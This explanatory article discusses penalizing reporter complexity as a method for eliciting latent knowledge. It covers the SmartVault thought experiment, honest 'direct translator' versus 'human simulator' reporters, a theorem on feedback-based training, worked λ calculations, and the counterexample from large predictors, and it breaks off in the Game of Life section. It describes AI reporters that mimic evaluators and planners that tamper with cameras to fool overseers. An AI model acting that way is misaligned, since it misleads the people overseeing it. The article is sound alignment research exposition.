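# Penalizing reporter complexity to elicit a model's latent knowledge

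## Predictors, reporters and the two ways to answer a question

Penalizing reporter complexity is a proposed method for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a machine-learning model to report facts that its internal computation reflects but its ordinary output does not. Developers first train a model, the predictor, to forecast observations such as camera footage. They then train a second component, the reporter, to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. During the reporter's training, they add a penalty that grows with its complexity, hoping that the simplest reporter that answers well is also honest.

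In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the proposal to penalize reporter complexity. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They also gave the main counterexample, which is that honesty can become the more complex option when the predictor is large enough. ARC's short announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

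### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop very sophisticated robberies. No human knows how to work all the actuators, so an AI system runs them. Its core component is the predictor, which uses the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge forecast footage as good or bad, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for an action sequence whose forecast scores well.

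This search selects plans by how their footage looks. A plan that keeps the diamond safe scores well, but so does one that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal or a doctored camera. Humans cannot tell these plans apart by reading them, because many action sequences are too complicated to follow. More cameras would help to some extent. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because an elaborate enough plan might fool those too, and partly because the owners would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

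The predictor's state still has to reflect the theft. Suppose a plan leads to someone covering the lens with a picture of the diamond. From then on, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor can forecast it accurately only if something in its computation tracks the picture. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues use informal criteria for knowledge rather than a formal definition. The criteria are that some feature of the computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation is part of why the model achieves a low loss (the error score that training reduces).

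Whether a fact is latent also depends on whose point of view we take. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact as latent for the person who asks, whether or not it is hidden from the model. In its example, a drone streams its laser-ranging data to its operator. Both have the same data, but the operator cannot interpret it, so the shapes of nearby objects are latent for the operator, while the drone's software can estimate them well.

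A reporter that could use this information would solve the vault owners' problem even if they understood nothing else about a plan. They would ask "Is the diamond in the room?" about every candidate plan and discard those for which the answer is no. In the simplest version, the reporter is a second output "head" on the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what will happen, but outputs an answer instead of a video.

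Training the reporter requires examples with trustworthy answers, which are available only for events that humans can follow. The developers therefore let a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to understand from the footage and the action list, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy. For each example, a human sees the footage before, the actions and the footage after, and asks a question that seems to have a clear answer. The reporter answers from the predictor's state, and the human judges the answer. The loss is zero for a good answer and higher for a bad one. The developers hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly about plans that no human can follow. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already had to work out the situation, and translating the result into human language may be the most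 natural way to answer.

### What the two reporters compute

To find out whether the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues use a simple test case in which both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows, with probabilities for each node's values given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node can be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the nodes for the earlier footage and the actions to their known values, works out the joint probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads the forecast off the node for the later footage. The human uses a different net. After seeing the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, the human infers the likely values of its nodes and answers from the ones relevant to the question.

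The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", and the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator then loops through the points to find the diamond and checks which of the human's categories its coordinates fall under.

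The developers fear a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the action sequence and the footage from the predictor's state, runs a copy of the human's inference procedure on them, and reports what a human would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases. In one such case, a robber forces the door, the vault drops a steel shutter, and the diamond stays where it was. The direct translator finds the diamond at the pedestal's coordinates, sets its location to "inside the SmartVault" and answers yes. The human simulator extracts footage of the shutter and the untouched diamond, runs the human's inference on it, arrives at the same location and also answers yes.

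Suppose a much stronger AI chooses the actions, and its plan puts a thin screen in front of the lens. The screen displays exactly the footage of the ordinary night while the diamond leaves in the robber's bag. In the predictor's net, the diamond is at the coordinates of the bag, and other nodes represent the screen. The direct translator runs the same loop as before, finds that the diamond is "inside a robber's pack" and answers no. The human simulator again extracts footage of a shutter and an untouched diamond. The only difference a human would see from the earlier input is the action list, which means nothing to them, so the simulator again answers yes.

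A careful human would do no better. For example, if the human's net gives a 99% probability to the diamond being safe and a 0.01% probability to a theft that leaves flawless footage, then after the human sees flawless footage, the probability of theft is still only about 0.01%. The action list could in principle reveal the trick, but the human's net has no node for it.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
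|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A crooked photograph covers the lens and the diamond goes | Obviously doctored | No | No | Yes |
| A perfect screen covers the lens and the diamond goes | Diamond on pedestal | No | Yes | No |

The third row shows that examples of tampering do not by themselves separate the two reporters. Only tampering that fools the human would separate them, and the human cannot label it correctly.

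Let *z* be the predictor's state, *v*(*z*) the footage and actions that can be read off it, *T* translation and *H* the human's inference. The direct translator answers *T*(*z*) and the human simulator answers *H*(*v*(*z*)). A human who has watched the footage provides each training label, so the label is *H*(*v*(*z*)). The human simulator therefore gets zero loss on any training set, while the direct translator gets zero loss only because the developers have chosen examples on which *T*(*z*) and *H*(*v*(*z*)) agree.

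If the human makes even one labelling mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator does not, so the dishonest reporter fits the labels better. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They see several ways to reduce errors, such as counting an answer as wrong only when the human is confident that some alternative is better. They also expect a method that favours the direct translator on perfect data to tolerate a few errors, since an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should do no harm if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter. Postponing the problem seems reasonable, but any penalty must then also favour honesty by enough to outweigh the remaining mistakes.

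Better labels do not obviously break the tie either, since a simulator of a better-informed human can replace the original simulator. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower its loss, and the loss alone does not determine which of two tied reporters it would find.

### The worst-case standard

On that last point, Christiano and colleagues apply a stricter test than the experiments many engineers would rely on. They consider a training strategy to have failed if it yields a dishonest reporter for any plausible predictor, however unlikely that predictor may be.

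They apply the standard through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker proposes a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might reason. The builder then names the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker names a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can respond by asking for details until the scenario contradicts itself, or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all. If the response succeeds, the breaker has to propose a new case; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The plain approach of training on easy questions and hoping the reporter generalizes well failed in the first round, when the breaker proposed the Bayes-net case and named the human simulator as the bad reporter.

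The breaker has to exhibit a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its own successful forecasts show that the right answer was available to it. The breaker can use a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, but not a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon over many years, because it is unclear what the right answer would be in that case. The builder may use only a little more computation than it would take to train the same system without any safeguard. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then opened the game to outsiders, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one.

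Christiano and colleagues accept the objection that no trained network will literally do inference in a Bayes net, and expect real models to be a mess of heuristics, correlations and several kinds of reasoning. They reply that a model could still reason like a Bayes net about some parts of the world some of the time, and that there is no apparent reason why a good strategy should fail when the predictor does. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty any easier to train. This is a convincing case for using the Bayes net example to weed out strategies. But it gives no estimate of how often the failure would occur in systems that people actually build, and a strategy that fails this test may still be worth having.

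They accept such a severe test because they worry that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The test is also practical, because breaking a strategy on paper takes far less time than implementing it. Nobody knows whether any strategy can pass. Christiano, one of the three, gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

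### A theorem about feedback

For more than four years, the case against learning from feedback alone rested on informal arguments of this kind. Friedl and colleagues then formally proved the tie between the two reporters.

Friedl and colleagues work with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for the score, or utility, that training tries to raise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. Here the decision is an answer to a question about some variable. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will sometimes honestly make a false call. However, Friedl and colleagues prove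 that for agents with enough capability and information, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, provided that someone can tell which answers are correct.

That someone is the evaluator. Like the agent, it sees only some of the variables, and it rewards an answer that matches its own best guess. The theorem concerns a training strategy that has access to a limited set *S* of distributions, each of which is one way that the environment's probabilities could be set. It assumes the following:

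- The training score rewards exactly those answers that agree with the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on any distribution in *S*, but does make mistakes on at least one distribution outside it.
- The strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on *S*, that is, agents whose policy earns the highest possible score on every distribution in *S*. Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, training may output any one of these agents.

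Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an "evaluation simulator" rather than using ARC's term "human simulator", because the evaluator need not be a person.

The proof compares two scoring rules, one that rewards the true answer and one that rewards the evaluator's answer. On *S* the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal under both rules. An agent that is optimal under the second rule everywhere is therefore also optimal under the first rule on *S*. The strategy is indifferent between this agent and the other policies that are optimal there, so training may output it. But the evaluator errs on some distribution outside *S*, and there the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with code review. A model that labels ordinary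 programs correctly may have learned to predict either which programs are correct or which ones the engineer would pass. The difference appears only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

A companion theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn. Every robustly capable agent then must be an evaluation simulator, not just may be one. This is the formal counterpart of ARC's worry about labelling errors. The theorem holds under narrower technical conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except the score.

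The main theorem depends almost entirely on the indifference assumption. Under that assumption, a strategy may output any agent that does perfectly in training, so the rest of the proof only has to show that one such agent is not honest. The theorem gives no probability of getting that agent, so honest agents could still be the usual outcome. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues describe the result as ruling out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and produces an honest agent "with certainty". Real training procedures do favour some models over others that score equally well, but developers do not understand these tendencies well enough to count on them. The definition of indifference covers this with the phrase "for all the developers know".

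The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers share one set of variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside ontology mismatch, where a model represents the world in terms that do not line up with human concepts. The assumption makes the negative result more telling, because training can still produce the simulator even when honest reporting should take little more than looking up the right variable by name. A mismatch makes the honest reporter more complex, since it must also translate, and a complexity penalty has to deal with that added complexity.

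A penalty on the reporter's internal structure avoids the theorem by breaking its indifference assumption. If the penalty is reliably lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, it is no longer true that the strategy might output either one. Friedl and colleagues' definition of a training strategy allows such a penalty, since it leaves the training algorithm and the model's architecture to the developers. But they don't discuss simplicity or regularization, which adds a term to the loss that favours some models over others that fit the data equally well. The closest they come is a line on future work that mentions feedback from interpretability methods, which read a model's internals directly. Their theorem is therefore not evidence for or against the complexity penalty.

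The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had informally reached a similar view of feedback. In its contest rules, ARC wrote that it suspected better data alone could not solve the problem, and that the loss probably needed a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. It allowed one possible exception, which was to make the loss computationally hard to game, perhaps with consistency checks or AI assistance for the human judges.

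Christiano and colleagues consider several structural terms, the first of which is complexity. The standard theoretical measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object in a fixed code such as a programming language. Pointing to one node in a net of a million takes about 20 bits, while writing out a whole second net takes enough bits to specify all its variables, arrows and probabilities. Since the two reporters have the same question-answering loss on error-free data, even a lightly weighted penalty on description length would favour the one with the shorter description.

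## The case that the honest reporter is the simplest

The hope behind the penalty predates it. Paul Christiano's 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes developers who train one AI both to do a job, such as making money for them, and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. They train it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, and expects the merger because executives have been in talks for a month, Christiano wants it to report the expected merger and the talks when asked. It doesn't have to explain why it made the trade, but its answers should include whatever relevant knowledge helps it do the job.

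This might work, Christiano wrote, if there is "some simple way to translate from the AI's model of the world" into ordinary language. A policy that did so, which he called the intended policy, would score well on good training data, and gradient descent might find it. He contrasted it with an instrumental policy, such as the human simulator, which answers well only because good answers earn a low loss, and which therefore goes wrong once humans can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists about alignment expected smart enough models to learn the intended policy, while many alignment researchers were very skeptical. A summary in the comments, written for the Alignment Newsletter, gave the optimists' reason, which is that answering as well as you can "feels like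 a much simpler way to give correct answers".

Intuitions about what gradient descent prefers are weak evidence. The complexity penalty makes the preference for simplicity an explicit part of training, so the remaining question is which of the two reporters has the shorter description.

### What each reporter has to contain

Christiano's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, formally models how an idealized human answers questions. The human assigns a probability to each possible history of the world and has a function *O* that gives the observations each history would produce. After observing ω, the human computes *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω), the probability of each history *s* given those observations. A function called Answer then turns this distribution and a question into a reply. For the question "Is there a cat in the room?", the reply might be that there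 was one until recently but it probably left just now.

The human simulator has to contain the probabilities over histories, the function *O*, a way to do the inference, and Answer. It also needs a rule for finding the footage in the predictor's state. The direct translator needs Answer too, since it handles the same questions about the same concepts, so that part cancels out of the comparison. Beyond that, it needs only one function per human concept, which computes the concept from the predictor's nodes. Christiano and colleagues argue that this should be the shorter description because the translator defines the concepts without recording how they relate to one another. For example, the simulator has to encode the fact that a diamond usually stays where it was a minute ago, but the translator doesn't, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is.

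Some made-up numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose the human's Bayes net has 250,000 nodes, each of which is either true or false and depends on five others. Naming those five takes about 90 bits. Each node also needs a probability for each of the 32 combinations of those five nodes' values, which comes to 320 bits at 10 bits per probability. The whole net takes roughly 10⁸ bits. The inference procedure and the rule for finding the footage add little, because the same procedure serves every node.

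Suppose also that the predictor has a million nodes and that each human concept corresponds to a comparison between two of them. For example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. Naming two nodes out of a million takes 40 bits. A translator for all 250,000 concepts therefore needs about 10⁷ bits, a tenth of the simulator's length.

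The factor of ten depends on how short the translating functions are. If each concept took 400 bits to locate in the predictor instead of 40, the advantage would disappear. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen with a large enough predictor.

The argument also depends on the simulator having to contain its own model of people. In his 2021 post, Christiano worried that an AI that already predicts people could reuse that machinery to imitate their answers, while it might have to build the machinery for translation from scratch. A reporter that could call on the predictor's model of a human would need little more than a pointer to it. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. In its strongest form, the proposal therefore needs some way to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people.

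### The penalized objective

The developers look for the reporter *R* with the lowest value of

*L*(*R*) + λ*K*(*R*)

where *L*(*R*) is the average loss on the training questions, *K*(*R*) is the reporter's complexity, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that the developers choose. They can think of λ as an exchange rate, which sets how much question loss they will accept to save one unit of complexity.

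Christiano and colleagues give pseudocode for this that adds a penalty, multiplied by λ = 0.1, to the question-answering loss. For the complexity proposal, the penalty is the squared L2 norm of the reporter's parameters, or the sum of their squares. It applies only to the reporter, so the predictor's complexity is not penalized.

They note in a footnote that the L2 norm is probably not the most realistic choice and that developers would have to take the reporter's architecture into account when applying it. They also mention early stopping, which ends training before the reporter has moved far from its starting point. They don't choose between these options because they expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all of them. The value 0.1 is a placeholder, and because it multiplies a sum of squared parameters, it isn't comparable with the values of λ per bit used below.

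With perfect labels and no penalty, the two reporters have the same loss. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, likens the choice between them to a coin flip. Adding the penalty makes the simulator's total exceed the translator's by λ(*K*_S − *K*_T), where *K*_S and *K*_T are the complexities of the simulator and the translator. The translator therefore has the lower total for every positive λ, provided that the simulator is more complex.

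This shows which reporter has the lower total, but gradient descent still has to find it. If λ is 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, the totals in the example differ by less than one ten-millionth, and the randomness of ordinary training could easily outweigh this difference. Christiano and colleagues assume that training will find whichever reporter has the lower penalty. That is reasonable for studying the objective, but it provides little information about how large λ has to be in practice.

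### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels give λ a minimum value. Suppose the humans mislabel 0.1% of the training questions and the simulator reproduces every mistake. If a reply that disagrees with the label has a loss of 1 and a reply that agrees has a loss of 0, the simulator's average loss is 0 and the translator's is 0.001, so λ must be large enough for the translator's lower complexity to make up the difference. But λ must also be small enough that the translator still beats very simple reporters. The simplest of these always gives the same answer, which takes almost no bits to specify and has an average loss of 0.5 if half the labels are "yes".

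| Reporter | Bits | Question loss | Total at λ = 10⁻¹² | Total at λ = 10⁻⁹ | Total at λ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10⁸ | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Direct translator | 10⁷ | 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.011 | 1.001 |
| Constant answer | About 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The translator has the lowest total only at the middle value. It beats the simulator when 0.001 + 10⁷λ < 10⁸λ, or λ above about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. It beats the constant answer when 0.001 + 10⁷λ < 0.5, or λ below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The upper limit is about 4,500 times the lower one, so developers with only a rough idea of the right value could still hit that range.

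More generally, let ε be the fraction of wrong labels. Some value of λ favours the translator over both rivals whenever ε is less than 0.5 × (1 − *K*_T/*K*_S). If the translator is a tenth of the simulator's length, the limit is 45%, so the method could work even with very sloppy labelling. If the translator is only 0.1% shorter than the simulator, the limit falls to 0.05%, and the example's 0.1% error rate would be too high. Christiano and colleagues think it is hard to tell how many errors a method will tolerate before knowing how strongly it favours honesty on perfect data, which here depends on how much shorter the translator is than the simulator.

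One standard way to set λ is to minimize the total number of bits needed to write down the reporter and correct its answers. If each wrong answer takes one bit to correct, λ is 1 divided by the number of labelled questions. The range of λ in the example then corresponds to between 20 million and 90 billion questions. Above 90 billion, the simulator saves more bits by copying the mistakes in the labels than its extra length adds. Collecting more data of the same quality would then make the dishonest reporter more likely.

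So far we have compared the honest translator with only two alternatives, and real training would consider many more. One is a patched translator, which reports honestly except where people tend to make a particular mistake, and copies the mistake there. Suppose all the wrong labels come from one habit that takes 10⁵ bits to describe. The patch reduces the loss to 0 but adds 10⁵λ to the penalty, so the patched translator scores better than the honest one unless λ is above 10⁻⁸. The honest translator is then selected for λ between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸. But if the habit takes only 10⁴ bits to describe, λ has to be above 10⁻⁷. The constant answer scores better than the honest translator at those values, so no λ selects the honest translator.

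A patched reporter is much worse than an honest one because the vault's planner searches for plans that earn approval. If, in one kind of situation, the reporter wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, the search will tend to find plans that create that situation.

Short reporters that do better than a constant answer lower the upper limit on λ in the same way. One that takes 10⁶ bits and has a loss of 0.05 beats the translator whenever λ is above about 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Together with the 10⁵-bit patch, it leaves no value of λ at which the translator wins. Comparing only the translator, simulator and constant answer therefore makes the penalty look safer than it is, even when the translator is ten times shorter than the simulator.

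### Fewer errors, wider range

Reducing the number of wrong labels lowers the minimum λ in proportion and hardly changes the maximum. If the error rate falls from 0.1% to one in a billion, the λ needed to beat the simulator falls from 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ruling out patches is the more important benefit. At λ = 10⁻⁹, a patch that corrects for one mistake in a billion questions would have to be shorter than one bit to reduce the penalized loss, so no patch would reduce it.

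The largest reduction probably comes from no longer requiring the reporter to match a human's answer exactly. A comment under Christiano's 2021 post points out that many strings of text answer a question correctly, and that predicting which one a person would write takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. Exact matching would therefore give the simulator an advantage on a large share of questions, including ones the human had answered correctly. Christiano and colleagues propose counting an answer as wrong only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, which removes this advantage because harmless differences in wording are no longer penalized.

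The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. If the diamond stayed in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance did badly, but its answer is not unambiguously worse than an answer of 90%. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by using a predictor whose state describes one particular outcome, drawn at random from those it considers possible. In any one outcome the diamond is either in the room or not, so a question about it has a definite answer.

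They would also train an AI critic to point out how a human's judgment might be wrong. Many of its objections would leave the human unsure, but this adds no errors because an unsure human passes no judgment. The developers need only enough remaining cases in which the human is confident and right. Christiano and colleagues estimate that people can reach error rates near one in a billion, given enough care and someone to highlight possible mistakes, but they give no experiment to support this.

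Applying such care to a billion labels would take a lot of work, so they suggest concentrating it on the few that matter. The developers would collect situations in which the simulator and the translator should disagree, and keep them out of the training set. They would then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, to find labels that push the reporter towards the simulator's answers. They could discard those labels or recheck them more thoroughly. This would work well against a few unusual mistakes, but less well against a habit that slightly affects many labels, which is the kind of error that allows a simple patch.

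### Narrow reporters

Christiano and colleagues suggest strengthening the proposal further by training separate reporters for different kinds of questions. One might answer only questions about which locations contain diamonds, and another might answer a single fixed question. A narrow translator has to represent only a few human concepts, but they argue that a human simulator would still need the entire human model to answer even one question well.

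In the earlier vault example, a translator for the single question "Is the diamond in the room?" needs only 40 bits. It beats a constant answer for any λ below about 0.0125, whereas the general translator needed λ below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The claim that the simulator still needs the whole human model seems too strong, since it might need only what people know about diamonds, cameras and burglars. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim. If the simulator needs only 10⁵ bits for this question, the translator beats it for any λ above 10⁻⁸, and the range of suitable values still covers a factor of more than a million.

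The larger λ also gets rid of the patches. At λ = 0.001, the narrow translator's total is 0.041 and the 10⁵-bit simulator's is 100. A patch that copied the mistakes on 0.1% of the questions would save 0.001, so it would lower the total only if it added less than one bit of complexity. The case for a complexity penalty is strongest here, because developers can penalize complexity heavily without losing the honest answer.

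A heavy complexity penalty also favours shortcuts. Suppose one of the predictor's nodes records whether a diamond appears in the picture. A reporter that read only this node would take 20 bits. It would be right when a robber takes the diamond in full view and wrong when a crooked photograph covers the lens. If a fraction *p* of the training cases contain such clumsy tampering, the shortcut's total at λ = 0.001 is *p* + 0.02, which is lower than the translator's 0.041 unless *p* is at least 2.1%. At λ = 0.0001, the required share drops to 0.3%. The developers should therefore include plenty of tampering that humans can recognize, even if it is rare when a weak AI runs the vault, and set λ no higher than necessary.

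Christiano and colleagues argue that a reliable answer to one question could still help developers who have many, because they could train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow reporters they had come to trust. A trusted narrow reporter can also supply a label that no human could, when a perfect screen covers the lens and the diamond is gone. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes and the narrow reporter answers no, so training now penalizes the simulator for its answer as well as its length.

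But a general reporter could comply by translating for the diamond question and simulating the human for everything else, which adds only the length of one narrow translator. This matters if full translation takes a longer description than simulation, because otherwise the penalty would already favour full translation. Suppose each concept took 800 bits to translate, so that a full translator needed 2 × 10⁸ bits against the simulator's 10⁸. The mixed reporter would stay shorter than the full translator until the developers had trusted narrow reporters for about half of the 250,000 concepts. Requiring agreement with a handful of narrow reporters would therefore do little to make a general reporter honest about other questions.

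## The case that a large predictor makes the honest reporter more complex

The penalty favors the direct translator only while its description is shorter than the human simulator's. Christiano and colleagues expect this to hold when the predictor's Bayes net is fairly small. In their counterexample, the predictor's net is so large, and so unlike the human's, that describing the translation takes more bits than describing the human. The penalty then pushes training towards the human simulator, even if every label is correct.

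### The counterexample as an argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On error-free training data, the two reporters have the same question loss, so the penalized objective favours whichever has the shorter description.
2. The human simulator's length depends only on the human, so it does not grow with the predictor.
3. The direct translator's length can grow with the predictor, and there is no obvious limit to this growth.
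4. So for some plausible predictor the translator is the longer of the two, and the penalized objective favours the simulator.

Under the worst-case standard, one such predictor is enough to defeat the strategy.

The premise about the simulator is nearly true by construction. The simulator's rule for finding the footage depends on the predictor, but every predictor has to output footage, so the footage is always easy to find. The premise does assume that the human stays the same while the predictor grows, which may not hold if developers use some of their extra computing power to improve the human's understanding.

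The argument depends mostly on the premise about the translator, which Christiano and colleagues don't prove. They argue that the translator can become more complicated as the predictor grows, and that nobody has identified a limit to this growth. The game between builder and breaker allows this kind of argument, but it is weaker than a proof that no limit exists. The translator could also keep getting longer forever and stay shorter than the simulator, if each increase were small enough.

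The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this situation a condition of its contest. A proposal had to work even if translating between the predictor's net and the human's was very complex, and even if the human's net was arbitrarily simpler than the predictor's. The condition also defeats strategies that don't penalize complexity. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, on the idea that a simulator's answers would be too predictable. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a human would think consistent with the footage. This trick is much simpler and faster than translating wherever simulating the human is.

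### Where the two lengths cross

Suppose the human simulator takes 10⁸ bits to describe, as in the earlier example, and the predictor takes *N* bits. The table gives the translator's length in bits for three made-up ways it might grow with *N*. The crossover is the value of *N* above which the translator is longer than the human simulator.

| Translator's length | *N* = 10⁸ | *N* = 10¹⁰ | *N* = 10¹² | *N* = 10¹⁶ | Crossover |
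|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of *N* | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ |
| Square root of *N* | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1% of *N*, up to a ceiling of 5 × 10⁷ | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ | Never |

The first two translators both grow without limit, but their crossovers differ by a factor of a million, and the third has no crossover. The counterexample needs only one of the first two rows to be plausible, so it can succeed without showing whether developers will ever build a predictor large enough to reach the crossover.

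The predictor's size alone would hardly lengthen the translator. In the earlier example, locating a concept took 40 bits in a net of a million nodes, and it would take 60 in a net of a billion. A thousandfold larger net therefore lengthens the translator from 10⁷ bits to 1.5 × 10⁷. For the translator to reach the simulator's 10⁸ bits through size alone, the predictor would need about 10⁶⁰ nodes, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But a translator that needs ten times as many bits per concept loses its advantage even at a million nodes. The translator loses its advantage as the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the human's grows, and size matters because a larger predictor has more room for such a mismatch.

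When some labels are wrong, the penalty becomes harder to set before the crossover. Suppose again that humans mislabel 0.1% of the questions. With a 10⁷-bit translator, the largest workable λ was about 4,500 times the smallest. With a 9 × 10⁷-bit translator, λ has to lie between 10⁻¹⁰ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the ratio is 55. At 9.9 × 10⁷ bits the ratio is 5, and just below the crossover no workable λ remains. Patched translators and other short reporters would eliminate the range at a smaller translator size.

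Beyond the crossover, every positive λ favours the simulator, and a larger λ favours it more. If the translator has 10¹⁰ bits, the simulator has 10⁸ and λ is 10⁻⁹, the translator's penalty is 10 and the simulator's is 0.1. Without the penalty the two would have tied, and gradient descent might have found the honest translator. Developers could not detect the change from the training loss, but the reporter's length might give them a hint. If they knew that no simulator could be shorter than 10⁸ bits and their reporter had 10⁷, it could not be a full simulator, though it could still be dishonest in some other way.

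Real predictors might reach the crossover at a larger size than a Bayes net would. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works up to 10⁹ parameters in a Bayes net might work up to 10¹² in a messy network, since most of the network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. They don't think this solves the problem, because the method would still fail above the higher limit.

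### Layers of abstraction

The main example is a predictor that represents the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in the room. If the predictor's nodes describe rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which collections of bodies make up a person. If they describe molecules, it also needs a rule for which collections of molecules make up a body. Atoms would require another rule, and fields another. Each layer between the predictor's physics and the human's makes the translator more complex, while the simulator still only has to infer what a person would conclude from the footage.

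Christiano and colleagues say that the example is not particularly realistic, and that nobody could extend it indefinitely because the physical world has only finite complexity. This leaves a gap between the example and the conclusion, because a finite stack of layers gives a finite translator, and the penalty fails only if that translator is longer than the human's model. The lower layers also seem likely to add little to the translator's length. A rule for how atoms form molecules applies everywhere in the room and to every question, so the translator has to contain it only once.

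In a footnote they add that if such a mismatch did arise, it would be an unusually good candidate for two remedies. Human science might keep pace with gradient descent by tracking how the new structures build up the old ones, and a suitable regularizer would probably pick out the right translation relatively easily. The example helps show how a translator could grow, but it is a poor guide to the predictors that Christiano and colleagues fear.

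The predictor might also work at a higher level of abstraction than people do. For example, it might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. To answer a question about one person, the translator would then have to work back down from those principles, because nothing in the predictor would correspond neatly to that person.

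They worry most about mismatches that don't fit into levels. The predictor might mix its heuristics for thinking with its beliefs about objects, or reason from a large tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. A few general rules cover everything in layered physics, but in a tangle the translator may have to find each concept separately and piece it together from many special cases. If the predictor tracked the diamond through 10,000 cues, each useful in different circumstances and each taking 40 bits to locate, a translator that used them all would need 400,000 bits for that one concept. At that rate, 250 concepts would use up the simulator's 10⁸ bits.

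In 2021, the best evidence Christiano and colleagues had for such a tangle was that language models contained some recognizable structures and many unrecognizable ones. They concluded only that translation might already be quite complex. Measurements on trained models bear directly on that claim, but the theoretical argument requires only that complex translation be possible.

### The Game of Life

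To check that the counterexample still holds under precise definitions, Christiano and colleagues work it out in John Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The advantage of this example over the SmartVault is that nobody can dispute what the correct translation is.

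The predictor uses these rules. Its state is a probability distribution over trajectories, which are complete histories of every cell. Humans and the predictor observe only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. To make a forecast, the predictor starts from its prior over trajectories, discards those that would have produced counts different from the ones observed so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. It then samples one of the remaining trajectories and uses its future counts as the forecast.

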